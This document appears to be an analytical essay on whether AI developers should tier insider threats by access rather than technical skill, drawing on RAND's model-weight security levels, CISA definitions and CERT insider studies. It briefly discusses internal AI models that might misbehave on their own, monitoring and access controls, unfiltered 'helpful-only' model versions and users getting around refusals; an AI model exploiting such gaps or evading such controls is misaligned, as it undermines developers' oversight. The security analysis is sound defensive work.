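# Ranking Insiders at AI Companies by Access Instead of Technical Skill

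## Insiders, model weights and why security plans rank people

An insider is a person who has, or had, legitimate access to an organization's systems, premises or information. Companies that develop advanced AI models have to guard against insiders as well as outside hackers. They cannot guard against everyone equally, so they sort possible attackers into classes in their security plans. They usually sort by capability, meaning the skill and resources behind an attack. An alternative is to sort insiders by access, meaning the systems, models and credentials each of them can get to. A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, such as a password, a hardware key or an access token. Choosing between the two methods requires some idea of what an insider could take and why anyone would want it.

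### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's involvement if they have suitable hardware and a program that fits the model's design.

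A stolen copy of a model's weights is commercially valuable. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, describes weights as a compact form of the months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing that went into training. A thief gets all of this at once and can reuse the model, or sell its services, at almost no further cost.

Safety is a second reason to prevent the theft of model weights. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that a stolen copy is entirely out of the developer's control. The developer can't recall it, and its new owner can train it a little further to remove its safety measures, use it for a rival AI program,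 or misuse it on a large scale.

Weights are the best-known target, but insiders can also reach them through several other assets. Some programs have to read the weights to work, such as the software that answers customers' questions. An employee who can change such a program may be able to make it send a copy of the weights elsewhere, even without permission to open the files directly. Encryption keys also matter, because encrypted weights are only as safe as the key that unlocks them. So do the systems that grant permissions, because an administrator who has no access to the weights may be able to grant themselves full access.

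Other assets are worth attacking for their own sake. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and proprietary code among the sensitive systems that staff and internal models can often access. They treat sabotage as a separate danger from theft. An insider can corrupt the next model's training without stealing anything.

The number of people with potential access to a model's weights depends on where the weights are kept. Developers tend to train models on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control. Once a model serves the public, according to *CloakLM*, the same static files have to work across rented processors, shared data centers and distant regions. Each location has its own administrators and technicians, some of whom the developer has never met.

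### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has the broadest official definition of an insider. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organization's resources, including its people, buildings, equipment, networks and information. The agency's examples include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers with a badge.

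The National Insider Threat Task Force, which a presidential order set up to help US agencies with the problem, uses a narrower definition. Its guide *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) counts any person "with authorized access" to much the same list of resources. The definition doesn't mention knowledge or past access, so it seems to exclude former employees, although the guide warns that an insider can do as much damage in the 30 to 90 days after leaving as before. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise concerns harm that a person does through authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly".

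None of these definitions mentions technical skill, the general ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. By "knowledge," CISA means familiarity with one organization's plans, prices, people and weak points, which a receptionist may have plenty of. CISA also divides insider threats into types, none of which is defined by skill. The types separate careless and accidental harm from deliberate harm, with further types for insiders who work with outsiders and for third parties such as contractors.

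Under these definitions, access makes a person an insider. The definitions don't include a way to rank insiders, so an agency could adopt CISA's wording and still rank its insiders by skill. But a ranking by access would extend an idea that official guidance already contains.

CISA's latest guide to insider threats, reissued in September 2026, suggests that the agency has not yet addressed whether AI changes which insiders are dangerous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people but does not assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly.

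### The public record of weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That wording leaves room for leaks such as the one in March 2023, when somebody put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public file-sharing network. Meta had already been sending the weights to researchers who applied, and the leak came from this group of permitted users, without anyone having to break into Meta.

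Two incidents from the autumn of 2026 test whether the finding still holds. One involved Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that hackers used the company's internal credentials in early October to enter customers' accounts. An investigation found that they reached payment details and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and partly built AI models. On October 24 an intruder broke into the outside cloud provider that houses the company's servers and accessed tens of thousands of files. This is close to weight theft and may include it, since a partly built model would normally have weights, but the report does not establish that anyone took a model. It also does not indicate whether an insider helped.

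The other incident did involve an insider, if the allegations are true. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The charge concerns intercepting conversations, and no court has ruled on it yet. In a statement reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

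The December 2025 finding therefore appears to hold in November 2026, though by a smaller margin. In the OpenAI case, the engineer's formal permissions would have understated what he could get to. He had no authority to enter that room or join the meetings in it, but prosecutors say he worked in the company's offices, and The Times of Israel reports that cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September. According to the summary of the complaint in PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), a chatbot account associated with his spouse, and linked to his own, contained questions about continuous recording, encryption and listening from a distance. The complaint does not establish that the spouse typed them. One unproven case cannot show that AI gave an insider skill he lacked, and an engineer might have managed without it.

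A record with no confirmed thefts is somewhat less reassuring than it first seems. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer has nothing missing to notice. In 2016, the National Insider Threat Task Force repeated an estimate that close to 75 percent of insider thefts go unreported or undetected. The problem is real, but the figure can only be rough because it includes thefts that nobody found.

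The same Task Force guide describes a theft of this sort. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, sold software that controlled wind turbines. It kept the program on a separate server in Europe and sharply limited access to it. Its largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, enticed a trusted employee in Austria, who had access to the server, to steal the source code. Sinovel had promised him a job and $1.7 million, but he received $20,000. Sinovel began refusing shipments in March 2011. American Superconductor learned why only in June, when one of its repair crews in China found a turbine running a version of the software that the company had never released. The company had been worth over $1 billion at the start of that year and was worth about $87 million in late 2015. Source code differs from model weights, but both are files that hold most of a company's value, and in this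 case one person with access to the server was enough for the theft.

### What a tier is for

A tier is a group of people whom a security plan treats alike. Tiers usually inform four decisions.

Companies can use a ranking of insiders to decide whom to vet. Background checks cost money and intrude on people's lives, so few companies would want to run the most thorough ones on everyone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, includes vetting adapted to "access to sensitive AI capabilities" among the field's priorities. The US government already does something similar. Under the standards explained in the Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), insider-threat duties extend to all "cleared" employees, including contract staff. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, so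 eligibility for access determines whom the program covers.

A company can also use tiers to decide whom to watch. It can log every action on a system that holds weights and have a person look into anything unusual. Doing the same for everything every employee does would give reviewers more than they could check, and the staff would resent it.

Engineers need tiers for a different purpose, to know which attackers to design against. Access controls that stop a curious colleague may not stop the administrator who manages them. If the plan assumes that such an administrator might turn malicious, the design has to change, for instance by requiring a second person's approval to export weights. RAND, an American research organization, takes this approach in its five security levels for model weights, each of which names a class of attack that the protections should withstand.

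A company's public promise to be "secure against insiders" means little until the company says which insiders. Bengio and colleagues note that only some developers publicly commit to guarding against insiders. Regulation is beginning to address the issue. Delaney and colleagues cite California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to protecting against insider threats. They recommend that developers tell regulators how many people hold each tier of access, but that this part of the report stay confidential because a detailed account of the defenses could help a malicious employee get around them.

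### Four things a tier could measure

A company that accepts that it needs tiers still has to choose what they measure. There are at least four options: skill, access, motive and potential harm. People tend to lump these together as "dangerous", though each can rank the same insiders differently.

A hypothetical company employs a penetration tester, who breaks into its customer website so that the company can fix the holes, and a storage administrator, who looks after the machines that hold an unreleased model. The tester is a gifted hacker but has no permissions on those machines. The administrator has never attacked a computer but can copy the model's weights with a few commands. The tester is bitter because the company passed him over for promotion, while the administrator is content. The tester therefore ranks higher by skill and motive, and the administrator ranks higher by access. The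 administrator probably also ranks higher by potential harm, but that depends on the model. If the company intends to publish the weights for free next week, a stolen copy would do little damage, and the tester could hurt more people by leaking customers' records, even though the administrator's access is unchanged.

Delaney and colleagues use a similar division when they break insider risk into means, motive and opportunity, terms borrowed from criminal investigation. They hold that harm requires all three. Opportunity is close to access, and they would measure it by access controls, monitoring and the number of people in each tier. They would measure means, which ought to correspond to skill, by testing the company's AI models: how much more help an internal model gives than a public one, how it scores on dangerous tasks, and how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards. They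 would therefore judge an insider's abilities largely by the tools that person can use, without testing the person's own skill.

The measures also differ in how well a company can observe them. Motive is the hardest to observe. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists warning signs such as anger at the employer, trouble at home or an unexplained interest in other people's projects, but cautions that an innocent person may show all of them and a guilty person none. Skill is easier to judge, though a person can hide it or acquire it after the assessment. To judge potential harm, a company has to predict what a thief would do with the asset. Access has the advantage that the company grants and records it, though the records may not cover everything a person could actually reach.

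The proposal to rank insiders by access builds on these differences. It would sort people into access tiers according to what they can reach, regardless of their skill. The storage administrator would go into the top tier and the tester into a lower one. The reasoning is that many employees had some useful access in the past, but few knew how to use it to commit a theft. If AI models now supply much of that knowledge to anyone who asks, skill no longer distinguishes the dangerous insiders from the rest, and access becomes more useful for identifying them. No single publication makes this whole argument. It is a reconstruction from several sources, including RAND's work on securing weights, the security policies of AI companies and the long practice of nuclear facilities, and none of those sources has endorsed it. Companies whose security plans once focused on a handful of expert employees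 would have to vet and monitor everyone who can get to the weights, or reduce the number of people who can.

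## How RAND's security levels classify insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sorts attackers who might steal a model into five classes and sets out the protection a company would need against each. An attacker's class depends largely on money, staff and expertise. The paper also places insiders on this scale, though it does not suit them very well because they may have little of any of these.

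### From attackers to security levels

RAND (2024) based the report on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and most of the others came from national security agencies or the security industry. Only two specialized in insider threats.

RAND's researchers defined five classes of attack, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a whole operation by how many people take part, how skilled they are, how long they have and how much they can spend. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a company needs against the class with the same number.

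| Class | Comparable operation | Time and budget | Access to the company beforehand | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | SL1 likely stops these attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person with their own hacking tools | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | None | SL2 likely stops most of these |
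| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months, up to $1 million (syndicates) | None for syndicates, significant for insiders | SL3 likely stops these attempts |
| OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100 people from several professions, with state support | One year, up to $10 million | Not specified | SL4 likely stops most standard operations |
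| OC5, top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years, up to $1 billion | Not specified | SL5 could plausibly stop most of these |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and the budgets are approximate upper limits. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, and said in 2024 that no company could achieve it yet.

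The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These range from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover. Most made the list because someone had used them successfully against a real target. The researchers also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew of but could not document publicly.

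With the experts' help, the researchers scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than an 80 percent chance. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, so taking over a useful employee account counts even if the hacker still can't reach the weights.

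These scores help determine the level at which a defense becomes necessary. Defenses against a vector start at the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3. RAND revised the levels over several rounds of consultation instead of applying this rule mechanically, partly because defenses interact and a company needs spare layers in case one fails.

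The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely over bribery, extortion and other attacks that rely on people, which matter most for insiders. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including password cracking and manipulating employees.

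### Syndicates and disgruntled employees in one class

Nevo and colleagues recognize that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and "preexisting organization access", which is the access an attacker has before the attack begins. They combine all five into a single scale, which they call monotonic, meaning that each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but defend it as a way to compare attackers roughly and to raise security requirements in steps as models become more capable.

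Access fits such a scale badly, unlike money, where an attacker with $10,000 can do everything that an attacker with $1,000 can do. The attackers in OC1 and OC2 and the crime syndicates in OC3 all start without access to the company. A separate clause adds insiders to OC3, with much less expertise and money than the syndicates but significant access to sensitive resources. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, who may know less about breaking into computers than the lone professional in OC2. OC3 as a whole can therefore do everything that OC2 can do, but the insiders in it may not be able to.

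RAND groups insiders with syndicates because robust defenses against either require comparable investment. RAND acknowledges that the specific measures overlap only partly, so SL3 includes the measures for both. An insider's place in the ranking reflects the cost of stopping one and does not imply that a disgruntled employee resembles a group of ten professional hackers.

The drawback is that the label doesn't show whether a company has protected itself against hackers or against insiders. A company with excellent defenses against hackers but none against its own storage administrators falls short of SL3, and so does a company with the opposite gap, although the two need quite different remedies.

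The feasibility scores have a similar weakness, because each reflects whichever member of the class is best at the attack being scored. The following scores are for vectors that work through people with access, and for two that need physical presence or hacking skill. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
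|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

OC3's score of 4 for zero-days presumably reflects the syndicates, since RAND assumes that insiders have much less expertise. Its score of 3 for physical access could reflect either an employee with a badge or a competent burglar. So a security team can't use this table to find out how dangerous its own staff are.

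RAND's list of 38 attack vectors also has no entry for an employee who simply copies files they already have permission to open. The closest entry, "bribes and cooperation", includes people who help an outsider because of a grudge or a cause of their own. Most of the vectors are ways to gain access that the attacker lacks, so a storage administrator who can already copy the weights doesn't need them. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but the method is suited to assessing attackers who have to break in.

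### Insiders who work for someone else

An insider belongs to OC3 only when acting alone or for a fairly small group. An intelligence service in OC4 can bribe or threaten an employee, and the scores give either approach a 60 to 80 percent chance of helping it obtain the weights of a company with SL1 protection. The service can also train someone and get them hired, which RAND calls candidate placement. These figures lend some support to the monotonic scale, because a state that lacks a senior researcher's access has a good chance of finding a senior researcher who will cooperate.

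Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, shows how such a partnership can work. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the operation set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz, where he allegedly delivered the worm on a USB device. The mechanic needed only access to the building because other people supplied the technical skill.

A recruited insider may not know whom they are helping. RAND warns that an attacker can pose as anyone and choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to a plan that would supposedly slow it down.

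RAND counts careless employees' mistakes among the openings that outsiders use, such as deceptive emails and badly configured software, and does not place these employees on the scale as attackers. It also has a separate attack vector for vendors who hold a company's data.

### SL1 and SL2

The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders because SL2 has to withstand OC2 attackers, who start with no access. RAND still calls insiders "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level."

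From SL1 onward, RAND expects a company to follow least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the permissions their current job needs. At SL1, the company can assign permissions using a handful of broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. At SL2, the security team must track who can access what, remove permissions people no longer need, and record every interaction with the model weights.

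But SL2 still lets the whole relevant development team access the weights. Researchers may also copy the weights to another server if the copy has the same protections. A company could meet SL2 without any program to detect or stop a team member who turned against it.

### The three caps in SL3

Insiders become part of the threat model at SL3, and here RAND stops treating them as one group. Authorized users can no longer open the weight files as they please and have to go through restricted interfaces. RAND then limits how many people may have each kind of access:

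- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights in a system that limits how much data comes out.
- At most 50 people may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections.
- At most 20 people may make copies of the weights.

These groups are access tiers, although RAND does not call them that, and none of the limits refers to skill. An average engineer who sets up new data centers might be among the 20, while a gifted hacker on the sales team would not be in any of the groups. The smallest cap applies to the permission that would be most useful to a thief.

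The numbers are rough. RAND gives no calculation for them, and although it allows 100 people output-limited access at SL3, elsewhere in its description of that level it suggests limiting such access to, for example, 50 accounts. It also does not say whether the three groups may overlap, so a company that filled all of them could have from 100 to 170 people with access.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The caps look like a compromise, since only the group that can copy the weights is small enough to satisfy the stricter experts. Nevo and colleagues nevertheless list reducing the number of authorized people among their urgent recommendations, along with insider-threat programs. They thought companies could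 carry out most of the urgent measures within about a year, but said that frontier developers had not yet implemented them comprehensively.

Other SL3 measures depend on access too. Every employee has a background check, but those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. Nobody has standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, so people must renew their permissions periodically. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Outside services get no access to the weights.

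One SL3 measure doesn't quite fit RAND's definition of insiders. The company must hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, and give the team employee credentials to test for insider threats. These testers have both an employee's access and a top hacker's skill, whereas OC3 insiders have the access but not much of the skill. RAND advises companies at this level to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or capabilities, which would justify testing for both together. The test is harder than the definition of OC3 requires, which probably makes it a better test.

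### SL4 and SL5

The rules for staff keep getting stricter above SL3, even though SL3 already deals with insiders, probably because the insider is now working for a different attacker. An intelligence service may be able to recruit several employees at once or place its own people among them.

At SL4, RAND divides the insider-threat program into two tiers by access. Employees who can reach internal resources, such as the company's network and code, come under a program like the one the US government requires for handling classified data. Those with direct access to the weights come under an equivalent of the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This would involve some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

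Several SL4 measures account for the risk that authorized people will conspire or that an attacker will take over their accounts. Even two people together need further approval to enter the area that holds the weights. Changes to the software that controls access to the weights take effect only after a delay, for example of at least 24 hours, so that other staff can notice and block malicious ones. Most employees cannot see some of the monitoring systems. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests but concedes that it is unclear how well they predict behavior.

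SL4 also covers executives and investors, who can do harm without any hacking skill. Employees need to know how to contact someone outside the company, such as the FBI, to report improper access in case a senior official is involved. The company has to vet its investors, who could otherwise press it to weaken its security.

At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, however much the company trusts them. The company has no backup way to recover encryption keys, so if someone loses a key, the data it protects is permanently lost. This is inconvenient, but it leaves administrators no recovery procedure to abuse. RAND adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, presumably because an attacker might threaten them.

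RAND has kept the same scheme in later work. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for facilities that would meet SL5. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) match five new levels for protecting research ideas to the same five operational capacities, and again group insiders with organized crime at the third level. Their experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for all five classes, including amateurs, whereas in the 2024 scores for model weights, bribery and extortion were unlikely to succeed for anyone below OC3.

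## The argument that AI makes skill a poor basis for ranking insiders

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, although it assumes that insiders have far less skill. If an employee can get expert help from an AI model, it is less safe to rely on that assumption, or on any security plan that treats most staff as harmless because they aren't hackers. How strongly this supports ranking insiders by access depends on which abilities a model can supply and how much insiders needed those abilities in the first place.

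### Three abilities that people call skill

"Skill" can refer to three abilities. Technical skill, the kind a hacker has, remains useful when people change jobs. Local knowledge is familiarity with one organization's systems, people and routines, such as which server holds the newest model or which alarms the night staff ignore. It is much less useful at the next employer. The ability to avoid notice draws on both, as well as on patience and self-control.

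Older models of attackers mix these abilities together. *Re-Thinking Online Offenders' SKRAM* (Maimon, Hinton and colleagues, 2017) describes a model by the security researcher Donn Parker that many security teams and investigators have used. It rates a possible attacker on skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motives. Authority means access to buildings or information systems, so the model already included access. Knowledge covers both attack methods and the intended victim's systems. These two kinds of knowledge need to be assessed separately, because anyone can study attack methods in a book or with an AI model, but a company's internal systems are much harder to learn about from outside.

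AI also makes it harder to separate two of Parker's elements, skill and resources. He counts software as a resource, along with time, money and hardware. An employee who starts using an AI model has gained a resource, but the effect may be much the same as gaining a skill. An employer who judged that employee by training and work history would miss the change.

Technical staff may be so dangerous because of their local knowledge. *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat*, a paper on simulating insider attacks, describes technical employees as "possibly the most dangerous because of their intimate knowledge". That reason concerns their familiarity with their workplace more than their ability to attack a computer they don't know.

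Many insiders try to avoid notice and fail. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) examined 52 incidents at information technology and telecommunications companies. In 74 percent of them, the insiders took steps to hide their identity, their actions or both. Some deleted or altered records, which takes some technical skill, but nearly as many just denied involvement. System logs still helped to identify the insider in 67 percent of cases. The study covers only incidents that somebody discovered, so these figures leave out the insiders who hid most successfully.

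### The argument in five premises

The case for ranking insiders by access has five premises:

1. An insider's tier should reflect how much harm that person could do.
2. The harm depends on the person's access and skill together.
3. AI gives unskilled insiders much of an expert's technical skill.
4. Skill therefore separates insiders less than it used to, and an employer can no longer infer it from a job title.
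5. Access still differs from one insider to another, and the employer records it and controls it.

The conclusion is that employers should rank insiders by access.

Delaney and colleagues support part of this reasoning in their work on the risks of AI models that companies use internally. They ask developers to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The case should cover means, motive and opportunity, and means include the ability to act covertly. They expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments based on a lack of opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its access controls and monitoring against simulated attackers.

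They want evidence on means, motive and opportunity, so that the safety case doesn't collapse if one part of it is wrong. They don't conclude that access should replace skill. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, but their reason applies mainly to AI models that might misbehave on their own. A very capable model in wide use may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm, so its developer has to rely on the model's motives. Employers have more choice with people, because they can often restrict an employee's access and still keep the employee.

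Premise 1 is easy to accept when a company uses tiers to decide whom to vet or watch. But engineers designing the defenses also need to know how someone might get past them, which depends partly on the attacker's skill. A company can rank its staff by access while testing its systems against highly skilled attackers, as RAND recommends at SL3.

### How much skill insiders needed before AI

According to Premise 2, skill contributes to the harm, but many insiders have done serious damage with very little skill. The best evidence comes from a series of studies by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers collected 149 American cases from 1996 to 2002, using news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They traced each incident back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and answered several hundred questions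 about each case.

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, carried out by 26 insiders. In 87 percent of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate system commands, and only 9 percent involved a script or program. The researchers found no evidence that any of the insiders had searched computer systems for weaknesses beforehand. Only 23 percent of the insiders held technical posts, and 39 percent were unaware of their organization's technical security measures.

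Two credit union employees, for example, had permission to update customers' credit reports. They took money to remove bad entries and invent good ones, which led to fraud losses of more than $215,000. A currency trader at an investment bank altered trading data over several years to make himself look like a star, and lost the bank over $600 million. In the most technical incident that Randazzo and colleagues describe in their introduction, an employee who had quit over his bonus left behind a program that deleted 10 billion files. The repairs cost about $3 million, far less than the trading losses.

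In 2005, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT examined 49 cases of sabotage across several industries, in which the insiders were much more technical. Kowalski and colleagues then studied cases of theft, fraud and sabotage in the information technology and telecommunications sector.

| Study | Cases | Kinds of harm | Insiders in technical posts | Simple methods | Authorized access at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
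| Randazzo and colleagues, banking and finance | 23 incidents, 26 insiders | 15 fraud, 4 theft of intellectual property, 4 sabotage | 23% | 87% used simple, legitimate commands | 78% |
| U.S. Secret Service and CERT, sabotage | 49 incidents | All sabotage | 86% | 61% used only relatively unsophisticated methods | 43% |
| Kowalski and colleagues, information technology and telecommunications | 52 incidents, 57 insiders | 30 with sabotage, 20 with theft of intellectual property, 11 with fraud (some had two) | 63% | 42% used only relatively unsophisticated methods | 50% |

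The bank cases are the strongest support for access tiers. If most insiders needed only the commands they used at work, a ranking by technical skill would have put them near the bottom. There would then already have been a good case for ranking by access in 2004, and AI would only have strengthened it.

The sabotage cases can't show whether the insiders' skill or their permissions made the difference, because technical people get powerful permissions to do their jobs. In these cases, 86 percent of the insiders held technical posts. Employers had also given 57 percent of them administrator access on hiring them, and another 33 percent some other privileged access. But in 61 percent of the cases the insiders used only relatively unsophisticated methods, which suggests that many technical employees did not need their technical skill for the attack.

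Among the information technology companies, 58 percent of insiders used at least one method that Kowalski and colleagues class as relatively sophisticated. That category is broad enough to include taking over an account, which in 30 percent of cases the insider did by using somebody else's username and password. Doing that doesn't require expertise. The researchers also note that most of the insiders had shown no interest in hacking.

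Non-technical staff were responsible for 75 percent of the incidents at these companies that cost more than $400,000, though that figure is based on only about a dozen incidents. Technical staff were responsible for 80 percent of the incidents that cost less. In one of the costlier incidents, an employee at a company that processed health insurance claims worked with organized criminals. They prepared false claims, and he got them through because nobody else had to check them. The scheme took nearly $20 million. The criminals could do much of the work themselves, but they needed someone with his access.

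These studies have several weaknesses as evidence about AI companies. The samples are small, and they overlap because all three studies draw on the same collection of cases, so their counts shouldn't be added together. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Randazzo and colleagues state that 23 percent of the 26 bank insiders, or six people, held technical posts, but elsewhere they describe the four saboteurs as the only ones who did.

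The researchers also studied only people who had caused harm and been detected. Without a comparison group of ordinary employees, they could not work out how risky any type of employee was. At the information technology companies, 63 percent of the insiders had technical jobs, but if 63 percent of all staff did too, technical staff were no more likely than others to offend. Skilled insiders may also be missing from the record because they were never detected, which would make insiders as a whole look less skilled than they are.

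The type of crime matters too. Fraud accounts for 15 of the 23 bank incidents, and only four involved theft of intellectual property, the category closest to stealing a model's weights. A clerk can commit fraud by entering false information through the normal screens, but stealing weights requires getting a very large file out of the company. Kowalski and colleagues describe a case more like weight theft, in which a member of a product development team stayed late two days before leaving for a competitor and copied hundreds of confidential files, including files for projects he didn't work on. He didn't need to break in because he had access to the files on the company's server.

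Most importantly, the easy cases depended on the victims' poor controls. In 70 percent of the bank incidents, the insiders exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications or procedures, such as checks that an employee could override. A company at RAND's SL3 would have fixed many of these weaknesses and allowed only a small group to copy the weights. Skill would then matter again for employees just outside that group, as would any help they could get from AI.

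### Where motive fits

Premise 2 also leaves out motive. A storage administrator who would never steal anything is a small risk, even with excellent access. One could reasonably object that a company should watch its angriest employees, regardless of their access.

The case studies give this objection some support. According to the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, 84 percent of the sabotage incidents were motivated at least partly by revenge. A grievance preceded the attack for 85 percent of the insiders, and 80 percent had already worried someone with their behavior, such as arguing with colleagues or repeatedly missing work. In 31 percent of the cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or actions.

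These signs are easier to recognize afterward. Innocent people show them too, and the researchers didn't know how many, so the 80 percent figure is little help in estimating how likely an unhappy employee is to attack. Maimon and colleagues make a related criticism of Parker's model. They argue that a wish for money, revenge or excitement can't by itself explain a crime, because people can satisfy the same wish legally. They would add personal traits and circumstances to the assessment, but that would give an employer more to judge and more ways to treat people unfairly.

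Motive can also change within a day. A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92 percent of the sabotage cases, most often the loss of a job. In one case, a graphic artist attacked his company's website on the day its president told him he would be suspended. A ranking by motive a month earlier might have rated him safe, depending on how his bosses interpreted his poor attendance, even though he could already change the website.

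Motive is therefore more useful for deciding when to act than for assigning someone a tier. An employer can review a person's permissions before giving them bad news, or revoke those permissions promptly on dismissal. It still needs a record of access to know which permissions to deal with first. Greed is harder to plan for, since it may have no trigger visible to a manager. At the information technology companies, 37 percent of the insiders wanted financial gain.

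### What AI adds to an unskilled insider

Premise 3 depends on two claims that are easy to confuse: that AI models have an expert's technical skill, and that an unskilled person can use that skill.

Good evidence supports the first claim. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities on its own, and released it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic had no plans at the time for a general commercial release, because the model could have sped up attacks on major operating systems and web browsers. People inside Anthropic had an early version from February 24, at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

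A test of a model working alone does not measure how much the model would help an insider. An unskilled employee still has to decide what to ask for, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the plan without alarming anyone, so the test can overstate the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model attacking a practice network from outside has to get in first, while an employee already has a working account.

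Delaney and colleagues recommend both tests of the model alone, such as the hacking test Cybench, and controlled experiments on how much more it helps people than public models do. Only the experiments come close to testing premise 3. The three studies they cite as examples all concern biology. One compared how well people planned laboratory work with viruses when they had Mythos Preview, an older model, or no AI help. An equivalent experiment for insiders would give ordinary employees realistic permissions on a copy of a company's systems and measure how far they got with and without AI. Until someone runs one, premise 3 is a plausible inference from what models can do.

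Delaney and colleagues compare internal models with public ones to find out how much risk an internal model adds, which is also a somewhat different question from the one behind access tiers. On their measure, a company has a stronger safety case if its internal model offers little more help than public ones. That could be true even if every employee were far more capable than five years ago, because public models have improved too. For ranking insiders, the total help matters, wherever it comes from. Delaney and colleagues set aside the harm that insiders could do without internal models, so their paper can't settle this broader question.

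Safeguards limit the help an insider can get from AI. Commercial models refuse many harmful requests, although users sometimes find ways around the refusals. But AI companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, for staff to use in testing. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people with access to these versions. An employee with such access may have an assistant that will not refuse, so a person's effective skill at an AI company depends partly on their access. Safeguards are also weaker for models with published weights, because someone who runs one privately is outside the developer's controls, just as a thief with a stolen copy would be.

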